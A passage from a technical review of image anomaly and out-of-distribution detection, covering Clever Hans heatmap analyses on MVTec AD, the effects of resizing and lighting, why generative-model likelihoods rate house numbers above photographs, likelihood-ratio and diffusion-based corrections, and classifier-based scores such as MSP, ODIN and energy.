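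where $\bar x$ is the average training image. The density estimate has collapsed into a distance from the mean. No two planks have the same grain, so the grain of any plank differs from the average plank almost everywhere. Suppose it differs by 0.1 at each of 50,000 pixels, and a hole changes 100 pixels by 1. The grain adds $50{,}000 \times 0.01 = 500$ to the squared distance and the hole adds 100, so five sixths of the score comes from the grain.

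The same approximation would explain an odd result on MNIST-C. KDE had an AUROC of about 8% on two kinds of blurred digits, so it nearly always scored them as more normal than clean ones. Blurring turns black and white into grey, which moves a digit closer to the average image.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error measures how hard something is to rebuild, not how unusual it is. The contamination on the bottle was easier to rebuild than some normal details near the rim. Kauffmann and colleagues add that the reconstruction of an anomaly can be far from any real image, so comparing the two reveals little about what is wrong. For example, one MNIST-C distortion turned the inside of each digit from white to black, leaving only an outline. The autoencoder detected it with an AUROC of 100%, but the heatmap covered only the contours.

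The problem with the deep model is that its network discards information. A classifier benefits from ignoring variation that does not help separate its classes, and its pooling layers and activation functions compress that variation. A defect that appears only in a compressed direction contributes little to the distance, so something else in the image must account for a high score.

If these explanations are right, more training images would not help. The case is stronger for KDE, where the conclusion follows from algebra once the distances are nearly equal. For the other two models, it rests on a plausible reading of individual heatmaps, because the researchers did not change either model's structure to test whether the effect went away.

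Kauffmann and colleagues also combined the three models, reasoning that each has a different weakness. They standardised each model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, then averaged them. The combination had a lower AUROC than the deep model alone, but it also had a lower Clever Hans score, and they rank it first when both measures are considered. They expect it to generalise better because its heatmaps show that it uses a wider range of features, but they did not test any of the models on images taken under changed conditions.

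### What a poor heatmap proves

A heatmap can miss the defect because the detector used the wrong pixels or because the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation is unlikely for KDE, because its squared distances are sums over pixels. The autoencoder's error is also a sum over pixels, but relevance propagation treats the reconstruction as fixed, so it ignores how a stain in one place might spoil the reconstruction elsewhere. The deep model has the highest Clever Hans scores but also the least certain explanations, because its heatmap depends on a rule applied through many layers, and a different rule would give a different heatmap.

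The cosine measure also penalises heatmaps that correctly mark only part of a defect. If a heatmap is spread evenly over a fraction $f$ of the defect's pixels and covers nothing else, its match with the defect mask is $\sqrt f$. If a detector with a perfect AUROC responds only to the outline of a scratch, and the outline is a quarter of the scratch's pixels, it gets a match of 50% and a Clever Hans score of 50. On MNIST-C, the deep model had an AUROC of 100% and a Clever Hans score of 59.7 for digits with added stripes. Its heatmaps highlighted the edges of the stripes, which are surely part of the anomaly. A heatmap confined to a sixth of the altered pixels would give about that score.

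A useless detector can also get a high Clever Hans score. If the defect covers 1% of the image and the heatmap is uniform, the match is 10%. An AUROC of 50% then gives a score of 40, even though the detector does no better than chance. The KDE result for the zipper is partly of this kind, since its AUROC of 61.4% is not far above chance. The score is best used to decide which heatmaps to inspect.

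The 96.4% for the toothbrush also calls for caution. Kauffmann and colleagues rescaled the deep model's features to get the best AUROC on a validation set that contained some outliers, but tuned KDE and the autoencoder on normal images only. MVTec has defective images only in its test sets, so the outliers probably came from there. The toothbrush test set is also tiny, with 30 defective and 12 sound images according to the counts in *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026). AUROC therefore compares only 360 pairs of defective and sound images, and moving one sound toothbrush from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower it by 8.3 points.

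### Better resizing, more missed defects

A more direct test is to change the suspect feature, leave the defects in place and see whether the detector still works. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (preprint 2024, *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2025) applies this test to MVTec AD. The figures here are from the preprint.

The study's main detector, D2Neighbors, compares raw pixels:

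$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_j \rVert_p^p}, \qquad \lVert x - x_j \rVert_p^p = \sum_i |x_i - x_{ji}|^p.$$

With $p = 2$, this is the KDE score plus a constant. The researchers set $\gamma$ so that, on average, about a quarter of the training images effectively contributed to the score. They kept the five categories in which this simple detector had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9: bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood.

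Their heatmaps mostly covered the defects but also included a good deal of background. To find out what in the background mattered, the researchers split the score by spatial frequency. An image is a weighted sum of cosine patterns $v_k$ that range from smooth gradients to alternation from one pixel to the next. These patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, so

$$\lVert x - x_j \rVert^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k \cdot (x - x_j)\big)^2,$$

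and each frequency has its own exact share of the squared distance. The defects showed up mainly in the middle frequencies. The high frequencies came from wood grain, specks on pills, the print on capsules and the individual bristles of toothbrushes.

The researchers then changed how they shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps one pixel from each small block and discards the rest, which turns fine texture into noise. The new method included antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels and removes most of that noise. The pictures looked better, but the average F1 of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

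A better picture can make a detector miss a defect, as the plank with the hole shows. With the old resizing, a sound plank scores about 500 and the plank with the hole about 600, so a threshold of 550 separates them. Suppose antialiasing cuts the differences in grain to a quarter of their size. Their contribution to the squared distance falls to a sixteenth, while the hole still adds 100, so the two planks score about 31 and 131. The defective plank still has the higher score, but both scores are far below the threshold.

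How much of the measured loss is of this kind depends on whether the thresholds were reset, and the capsule results suggest they were not. A detector that flags every image catches every defect, so if $D$ of the $T$ test images are defective, its F1 is $2D/(T + D)$. With 109 defective capsules among 132 images, that comes to 0.90. Resetting the threshold to maximize F1 on these images would give at least that score, yet the F1 of D2Neighbors on capsules fell to 0.73. A new threshold would therefore have recovered some of the loss and perhaps most of it. AUROC would show how much of the loss remains regardless of threshold, but the study does not report it. Even if a new threshold would recover the loss, a factory that updates its image software without recalibrating its detector would still miss the defects.

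The same arithmetic makes the original results look less impressive. Flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.92 on pills and an average of 0.88 over the five categories. D2Neighbors' best scores on capsules and pills (0.91 and 0.92) were nearly the same as those from flagging every image.

### The choice of norm, PatchCore and a blur layer

The exponent $p$ in the distance determines the weight of many small differences relative to a few large ones. In the plank example, the hole changes 100 pixels by 1, so it contributes 100 for any exponent. The grain contributes 5,000 with $p = 1$, 500 with $p = 2$ and only 5 with $p = 4$. The hole's share of the score rises from 2% to 17% to 95%. The average results for D2Neighbors follow the same order. The table shows F1 before and after the change in resizing, first for the plain detectors and then with a repair that blurs the images.

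| Detector | Old resizing | Antialiased | Blurred, old resizing | Blurred, antialiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, $p = 1$ | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, $p = 2$ | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, $p = 4$ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Capsules show the advantage of a higher exponent most clearly. Their defects are small, while the surface under them produces noise all over the image. F1 fell to 0.45 with $p = 1$ but only to 0.88 with $p = 4$. For toothbrushes, the lower exponent did better, with an F1 of 0.87 for $p = 1$ and 0.75 for $p = 4$. A high exponent makes the score depend on a few extreme pixels, and antialiasing may soften those pixels when the defect is as thin as a bristle.

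PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues published in 2022, is a much stronger detector and remains a standard baseline. It passes each normal image through a pretrained network, takes features $\phi_k(x)$ from the middle layers at each patch position $k$, and stores a collection of them in a memory bank $u_1, u_2, \dots$. To score a new image, it finds the closest stored feature for each patch and keeps the largest of these distances:

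$$s(x) = \max_k \min_i \lVert \phi_k(x) - u_i \rVert.$$

The image's score is the maximum of its patch scores, so small differences in thousands of background patches cannot add up. A patch can also match a stored feature from anywhere in a training image, so the grain does not have to be in the same place.

PatchCore's F1 still fell from 0.92 to 0.85. About three quarters of the loss came from toothbrushes, where it dropped from 0.89 to 0.64, while wood barely changed (0.98 to 0.96). The researchers suggest that the pretrained features respond strongly to the regular pattern of bristles and that a thin bent bristle no longer registers once antialiasing has weakened it. They also found a related problem in PubMedCLIP, a pretrained model for medical images, which matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients by the text labels on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on its features wrongly flagged 40%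 of the negative X-rays from one source and none from the other.

To fix this, the researchers added an 11 by 11 pixel Gaussian blur in front of each detector before training, to remove high frequencies from both training and test images. On the antialiased images, this raised F1 from 0.80 back to 0.93 for D2Neighbors with $p = 2$ and from 0.85 to 0.96 for PatchCore. PatchCore also improved on the original images, from 0.92 to 0.97, so fine texture had been hurting its performance even without any change in resizing. Blurring reduced F1 on the antialiased images in only one category, wood under PatchCore, from 0.96 to 0.95.

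However, the researchers chose the blur after finding that high frequencies were the problem, and they tested it on a change that mostly removes high frequencies. Blurring would be the wrong fix for fine defects, such as hairline scratches, and it does nothing about a new lamp or a shadow, which mainly affect the low frequencies.

### Changed lighting on MVTec AD 2

In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram and colleagues (2025) noted that the leading detectors on MVTec AD often differed by less than one percentage point, and they introduced a harder successor. The new dataset has more than 8,000 images in eight new categories, including transparent vials, reflective sheet metal and loose rice. Its test images come in several kinds of lighting, some of which may be missing from the training data. MVTec keeps the defect annotations of two test sets secret. One set has regular lighting and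 the other shows the same scenes in varied lighting, so the gap between a detector's scores on the two isolates the effect of the light.

The main measure is AU-PRO, which scores how well a detector locates defects. It is based on a curve with one point for each detection threshold. The curve plots the share of each defect's pixels that the detector flags, averaged over all defects, against the false positive rate, which is the share of defect-free pixels it flags. AU-PRO is the area under this curve up to a maximum false positive rate, rescaled so that 100% is perfect. MVTec AD 2 sets that maximum at 5%, much stricter than the 30% usual on the older benchmark.

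*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) compares its own results with published ones for two older detectors. INP-Former, from 2025, extracts a few prototypes of normal appearance from each test image and tries to rebuild the image's features from them. Since the prototypes come from the same image, one might expect them to adapt to its lighting. EfficientAD trains a small network to match a pretrained one's outputs on normal images and flags places where the outputs differ.

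| Detector and image size | AU-PRO, regular lighting | AU-PRO, varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, 512 pixels | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| EfficientAD, 512 pixels | 40.0 | about 25 |
| INP-Former with one prototype, 392 pixels | 37.1 | 34.0 |
| INP-Former with six prototypes, 392 pixels | 34.5 | 28.5 |

Varied lighting lowered EfficientAD's score by more than a third and PatchCore's by about a seventh. MSFlow, which estimates the density of network features, lost 51.1% of its AU-PRO, according to *SuperAD* (2025). INP-Former with one prototype had the smallest drop, about a twelfth. The detectors differ in training and image size, so their absolute scores are hard to compare, but each drop is relative to the detector's own score.

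INP-Former, with its default six prototypes, had an image-level AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD but only 63.4% on the public test set of MVTec AD 2. Most of this drop was not due to changes in lighting, since the AUROC was only 68.2% even in regular lighting. Underexposure lowered it by another 4.0 points, while overexposure made almost no difference. These figures come from one training run, with between 4 and 12 normal images per category in each kind of lighting, so differences of a point or two mean little.

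One result resembles the Clever Hans pattern. Under one of the altered lighting set-ups, INP-Former with six prototypes lost only 1.7 points of AUROC but 9.3 points of AU-PRO, which fell from 32.8% to 23.5%. It still ranked defective items above sound ones nearly as well as before, but it located the defects much less accurately. With one prototype, it lost slightly more AUROC (5.1 points) than AU-PRO (4.3 points). An engineer who tuned the number of prototypes by AUROC under changed lighting could therefore choose the version that is worse at locating defects.

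Lighting changes the whole image, including the defect, but *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) tests the background separately. Its version of MVTec AD keeps the original objects, defects and training-test split but puts random textures behind the objects. Popular detectors' performance fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and in some cases their ranking changed. The detectors presumably trained on varied backgrounds, since the new version is a drop-in replacement for the original. If so, variety in the normal images was not enough to make them ignore the background.

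The remedy proposed there is to locate the object first, using a visual prompt that indicates the region of interest, and to run the anomaly detector only on that region. The prompt supplies by hand some of the information about which pixels matter. This works for a bottle on a table, but in a close-up of a plank, the region contains both the hole and the grain, so the detector still processes the irrelevant grain.

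## Generative models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

A kernel density estimate compares whole images pixel by pixel, so it cannot learn that sound planks differ in their grain. Deep generative models can learn such regularities from the training images, and many also compute a density $p(x)$ for any new image. The obvious anomaly score is $s(x) = -\log p(x)$, which Bishop proposed for neural networks in 1994.

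Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN go through the pixel values in a fixed order and predict each from the ones before it. The predictions multiply to give the density of the whole image, so

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

A normalizing flow, such as Glow or RealNVP, is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same size. Training adjusts $f$ until the vectors look like draws from a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density is

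$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|,$$

where the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from a short random code and uses a separate network to infer the code for a given image. It gives a lower bound on $\log p(x)$ instead of the exact value.

Training raises the density that a generative model assigns to its training images. A density must integrate to 1, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere, and one would expect unfamiliar images to get low values.

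### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the opposite. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains house numbers from Google Street View. They also trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the average anomaly score in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image.

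| Training data | Score of unseen images from the same dataset | Score of OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigns a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times the density it assigns a typical photograph of the kind it trained on. In a similar experiment, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured an AUROC of 5.5% (*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*).

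Reversing the score would raise that to 94.5% but would make other results much worse. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, it detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.1%, which would fall to 0.9% with the score reversed.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted, so a few odd images could not account for the average. The effect also appeared in PixelCNN and a VAE, persisted throughout Glow's training, and remained when they averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained models. Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension (lower values mean higher likelihood).

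### Plain surfaces and predictable pixels

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to the background. The log-likelihood is a sum over pixels, and most pixels in a picture of a digit are black. Under a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Digits leave more of the picture black than clothes do, so the model rates them as more likely. Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of bacterial DNA, where the log-likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters in a sequence that were G or C. That share is a property of the whole genome and carries little information about the patterns that distinguish one group of bacteria from another.

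Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, propose image complexity as a more general cause. They measured complexity by the size of the losslessly compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was −0.9 or stronger across a dozen datasets. File size alone gave an AUROC of 7.7% for detecting SVHN, almost the same as Glow's 8.3%. The likelihood of random noise also rose as they averaged it over larger blocks. These noise images contain neither objects nor backgrounds, which favours complexity as the explanation.

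Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the flow. A coupling layer divides the pixels into two sets, keeps $x_a$ as it is and changes $x_b$ to

$$\big(x_b + t(x_a)\big) \odot e^{s(x_a)},$$

where neural networks compute $t$ and $s$, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The layer adds the sum of the values of $s(x_a)$ to the log-likelihood, so training favours large ones. But a large $s$ also magnifies whatever is left of $x_b$ after adding $t$, and the Gaussian penalises large values. The layer can only afford a large $s$ if $-t(x_a)$ predicts $x_b$ closely. With the usual checkerboard split, every pixel in $x_b$ has neighbours in $x_a$, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any picture. A flow trained only on clothes could therefore fill in the missing pixels of handwritten digits as well.

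They then narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers to stop them from copying neighbouring pixels. This reversed the ranking for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, giving clothes the higher likelihood. For a flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the change shrank the gap, but SVHN images still received slightly higher likelihoods than faces. Because the experiment changed the suspected cause directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, PixelCNN and VAEs have no coupling layers and fail in the same way, so coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation.

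The three accounts overlap a great deal, because a plain background compresses well and is easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a model treats the difference between each value and its neighbours as Gaussian, with the training images' standard deviation. In smoother images with half that standard deviation, the average log density rises by $\tfrac12(1 - \tfrac14) = 0.375$ nats per value (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Over 3,072 values, the increase is 1,152 nats, and a strange object would probably lower the log density by far less than that.

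Nalisnick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from pixel variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average image, but SVHN varies less around it in all three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximation based on these variances predicts that SVHN will have the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. Shifting the pixels of either dataset towards grey raised its likelihood, much as blurring made digits score as more normal under the kernel density estimate.

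### High density without typical images

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, despite giving house numbers a high density. A high-dimensional Gaussian has the same property. For $d$ independent standard normal values,

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12 \lVert x \rVert^2,$$

which is highest at the centre, $x = 0$. The squared length $\lVert x \rVert^2$ of a random draw averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. With $d = 3{,}072$, it is about 3,072 give or take 78, so nearly every draw lies about 55 units from the centre. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at a typical draw, but the region around the centre has so little volume that draws practically never land there. Statisticians call the shell that contains nearly all the draws the typical set.

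Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. For a batch of $M$ images, their score is

$$s = \left| \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But batches in which every image comes from the same source are rare in practice. Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided score on single images, which raised the AUROC for SVHN from 8.3% to 84.5% but lowered it for CelebA from 62.1% to 45.8%.

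Typicality explains how a strange image can have a high density, but not why images of house numbers do. An atypical image can also have a typical likelihood. Glow trained on CelebA gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same distribution of likelihoods, so no test based on the likelihood alone could separate them. In the Gaussian example, a vector with 55.4 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others has the typical length, although it would never occur by chance.

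Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use this second kind of evidence in *The Signal in the Noise*. They find that flows map OOD images to noise vectors that are highly atypical in ways the likelihood does not capture, so their detector tests how well the vector fits the noise distribution. They report that the detector has no bias towards simple images.

### Subtracting a background model

Ren and colleagues instead try to remove the background's contribution. Suppose an image consists of a background $x_B$ and an object $x_S$ that are independent of each other. Then

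$$\log p(x) = \log p(x_B) + \log p(x_S).$$

Nobody can reliably separate the two parts, but a background model $p_0$ that has learned only about backgrounds makes that unnecessary. The anomaly score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$s(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x) = \big[\log p_0(x_B) - \log p(x_B)\big] + \big[\log p_0(x_S) - \log p(x_S)\big].$$

If both models give the background the same density, the first bracket is zero and only the object counts.

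Suppose an unfamiliar image has a plainer background than the average training image, which raises its log-likelihood by 300 nats, and a strange object, which lowers it by 40. The model then gives the image a log-likelihood 260 nats higher than that of the average training image.

| Change in log-likelihood | Background | Object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model $p$ | +300 | −40 | +260 |
| Background model $p_0$ | +300 | 0 | +300 |
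| Anomaly score, $\log p_0 - \log p$ | 0 | +40 | +40 |

The image looks 260 nats more normal than average by likelihood alone, but 40 nats more anomalous after the subtraction. The correction depends on a close match between the two models. If the background model gave the plain background only 250 extra nats, the anomaly score would change by $250 - 260 = -10$ and the image would look normal again. The signal would also disappear if the background model had learned about objects and deducted the same 40 nats.

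To train the background model, Ren and colleagues replaced randomly chosen values in each training input with random ones, typically 10% to 30% of the values for images. They assumed that this destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics of the background intact. They also penalised large weights to keep the model from learning too much detail. In the table, AUROC is in percent.

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
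|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 8.9 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.5 | 93.0 |
| DNA of ten bacterial genera known before 2011 | DNA of 60 genera discovered from 2016 on | 62.6 | 75.5 |

The DNA test used fragments of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines. The best competing method, adapted from a classifier-based detector called ODIN, reached 69.7%. The ratio was also roughly independent of the share of G and C, as it should be if the subtraction works.

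The choice of settings for the background model is a weak point. Ren and colleagues chose them using other OOD data, such as NotMNIST (pictures of letters) for the Fashion-MNIST experiment. When they used only artificially corrupted images of clothes instead, the chosen settings achieved 95.8% on MNIST, which they present as evidence that tuning is easy. But their appendix shows that the same settings scored 41.4% on NotMNIST, worse than chance. A background model that works for digits can therefore fail for letters, and a user without examples of the next anomaly cannot find this out.

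Serrà and colleagues' correction for complexity has the same form, with a file compressor as the background model. A compressor that needs $L(x)$ bits for an image implies a density of $2^{-L(x)}$, so their score is $-\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$, with both terms in bits per dimension. It raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%, although results ranged from 78.7% to 97.4% in their comparison of compressors. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but mostly show other classes, it reached 73.6%. Some of this separation is unrelated to the new classes, because they compared test images with the model's training images. Unseen CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 61.8% in the same comparison, where the ideal is 50%.

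A familiar background causes a different problem. If a model is trained on waterbirds, a photo of a boat on a lake gets no extra log-likelihood from its background and loses 40 nats because of the unfamiliar object. But if ordinary variation in backgrounds gives the log-likelihood a standard deviation of 100 nats, the AUROC for detecting such photos is only 61%. A good background model would cancel this variation too. The two image experiments do not show whether the background model does so, because digits and house numbers also differ from the training images in how much plain surface they contain.

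### Diffusion models

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator since the early 2020s, learns to estimate clean images from copies with varying amounts of added noise. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. The model can also compute a likelihood, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that this likelihood has the same limitations as others. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from a typicality test on single images, but its test sets were SVHN, constant-colour images and a similar synthetic set. Two-sided scores had already done fairly well on SVHN and very well on constant colours with Glow.

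Most diffusion detectors add some noise to the test image, use the model to denoise it and measure how far the result is from the original. A model trained only on waterbirds should turn a boat on a lake into something more like a duck on a lake. But it also changes the ripples and reeds, and these changes can outweigh the change to the object.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Projection Regret*, correct for this by denoising twice. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the denoised version of $x$, and let $D$ be a perceptual distance, which compares images by the features of a neural network. In simplified form, the score is

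$$s(x) = D\big(x, \Pi(x)\big) - D\big(\Pi(x), \Pi(\Pi(x))\big).$$

Suppose denoising changes a calm lake by 30 and a bed of reeds by 60, and turning a boat into a duck adds 5. With a single pass, the boat on the calm lake scores 35 and an ordinary duck in the reeds scores 60, so the duck looks more anomalous. The second pass starts from a picture that already shows a duck, so it changes only the background, by 30 for the lake and 60 for the reeds. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 5 for the boat and 0 for the duck. As with the likelihood ratio, this works only if the background contributes equally to both terms. Choi and colleagues report that the method beat earlier detectors based on generative models by a significant margin.

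Newer detectors use signals beyond the size of the reconstruction error. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the covariance of the denoiser's estimate, which describes how much the plausible clean images differ from one another. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out that diffusion models sometimes reconstruct OOD images as well as normal ones or better. They combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, and report an average AUROC about 6 points above the strongest alternatives. However, Li and colleagues, whose critique also covers classifiers, found that a Diffusion Transformer can still fail badly at detection.

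### Whether a perfect density would be enough

One might hope that all these failures come from poor estimates of the density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density would not settle which inputs are anomalies, because it depends on how we choose to describe the data. If we describe each input $x$ by $y = g(x)$ instead, with $g$ invertible, no information is lost but the density changes to

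$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \dfrac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|}.$$

Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Measured by side length, every tile has a density of 1, so none is more anomalous than another. Measured by area, a tile with side $x$ has a density of $1/(2x)$, which is 5 for a side of 0.1 metres and 0.56 for a side of 0.9. Large tiles now look anomalous, although the tiles are the same. Using a standard image format does not avoid this problem, because standard formats store brightness on a nonlinear scale that suits screens and viewers, and nobody chose that scale to make anomalies stand out.

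A likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because a change of description divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But someone still has to choose the density in the numerator. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that plain likelihood is the optimal score if OOD inputs are spread uniformly, which amounts to a ratio with a constant numerator. In pixel space, nearly all images drawn uniformly look like television static. Serrà and colleagues' models detected random noise with an AUROC of 100%, but house numbers are a very different kind of anomaly.

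Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any finite training set, bounded density and finite set of outliers, another density exists that assigns the same values to the training images and arbitrarily high values to the outliers. Both densities fit the training data equally well, so the training objective cannot separate one that would detect the outliers from one that would not. Which one the model learns depends on its architecture and the way it trains.

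Recent experiments also suggest that a model that fits its training data better is not necessarily a better detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detect anomalies at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a memory bank of normal images, which gives normal images the higher likelihood again. The correction works even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the memory bank.

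However, *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found that longer training helped a diffusion model predict the errors of a scientific model. The diffusion model scores an input together with the scientific model's prediction for it, and this joint likelihood correlated clearly with the prediction error only late in training. This task differs from detecting unfamiliar images because a failed prediction is a more specific target and the score includes the prediction itself.

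The main defence of likelihood is that it fails because it is computed on pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports that likelihoods from a diffusion model trained on the features of pretrained encoders perform on par with the best other methods. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a similar improvement with RealNVP. Its AUROC for detecting SVHN rose from 6.0% when it was trained on CIFAR-10 pixels to 73.3% when it was trained on features from a network that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that lower dimensionality alone explains the difference, because the features still had 1,792 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for the pixels.

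This defence is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because replacing pixels with features changes how the data is described, and the encoder determines which differences between images matter. An encoder trained to classify photographs keeps whatever information helps it tell its classes apart, which can include the background.

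## Waterbirds: unknown objects on familiar backgrounds

A classifier trained to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds assigns one of those labels to every image, even a photo of an empty lake. Post-hoc detectors score images using such a classifier's outputs or internal features, so their scores depend on whatever it has learned about backgrounds.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an image $x$ into $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

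$$p_i(x; T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, which uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i(x; 1).$$

They warned against treating this probability as a measure of confidence, since their digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%. Using it to detect the noise still gave an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher values.

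ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, raises the temperature, for example to 1,000, and nudges every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the largest probability:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_i p_i(x; T)\big), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i(\tilde x; T).$$

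The nudge tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from a reduced version of ImageNet as the OOD images, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 held-out images from the same OOD set, although they report that the choice of tuning images hardly matters. Waterbirds has only two classes, so the largest probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and the temperature doesn't change the ranking. Rounding aside, any difference between ODIN and MSP on Waterbirds must therefore come from the nudge.

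The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall level. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had nearly the same maximum probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six out-of-distribution datasets, using energy instead of maximum softmax probability as the score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

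Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of the training images. However, adding the same amount to all of an image's logits lowers its energy by that amount without changing the training loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine the level of the energy, and the alignment is at best a tendency of the training process.

### Scores from internal features

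Just before the logits, the network represents an image as a vector of features $\phi(x)$. ResNet-18, the network in the Waterbirds experiments, has 512 of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

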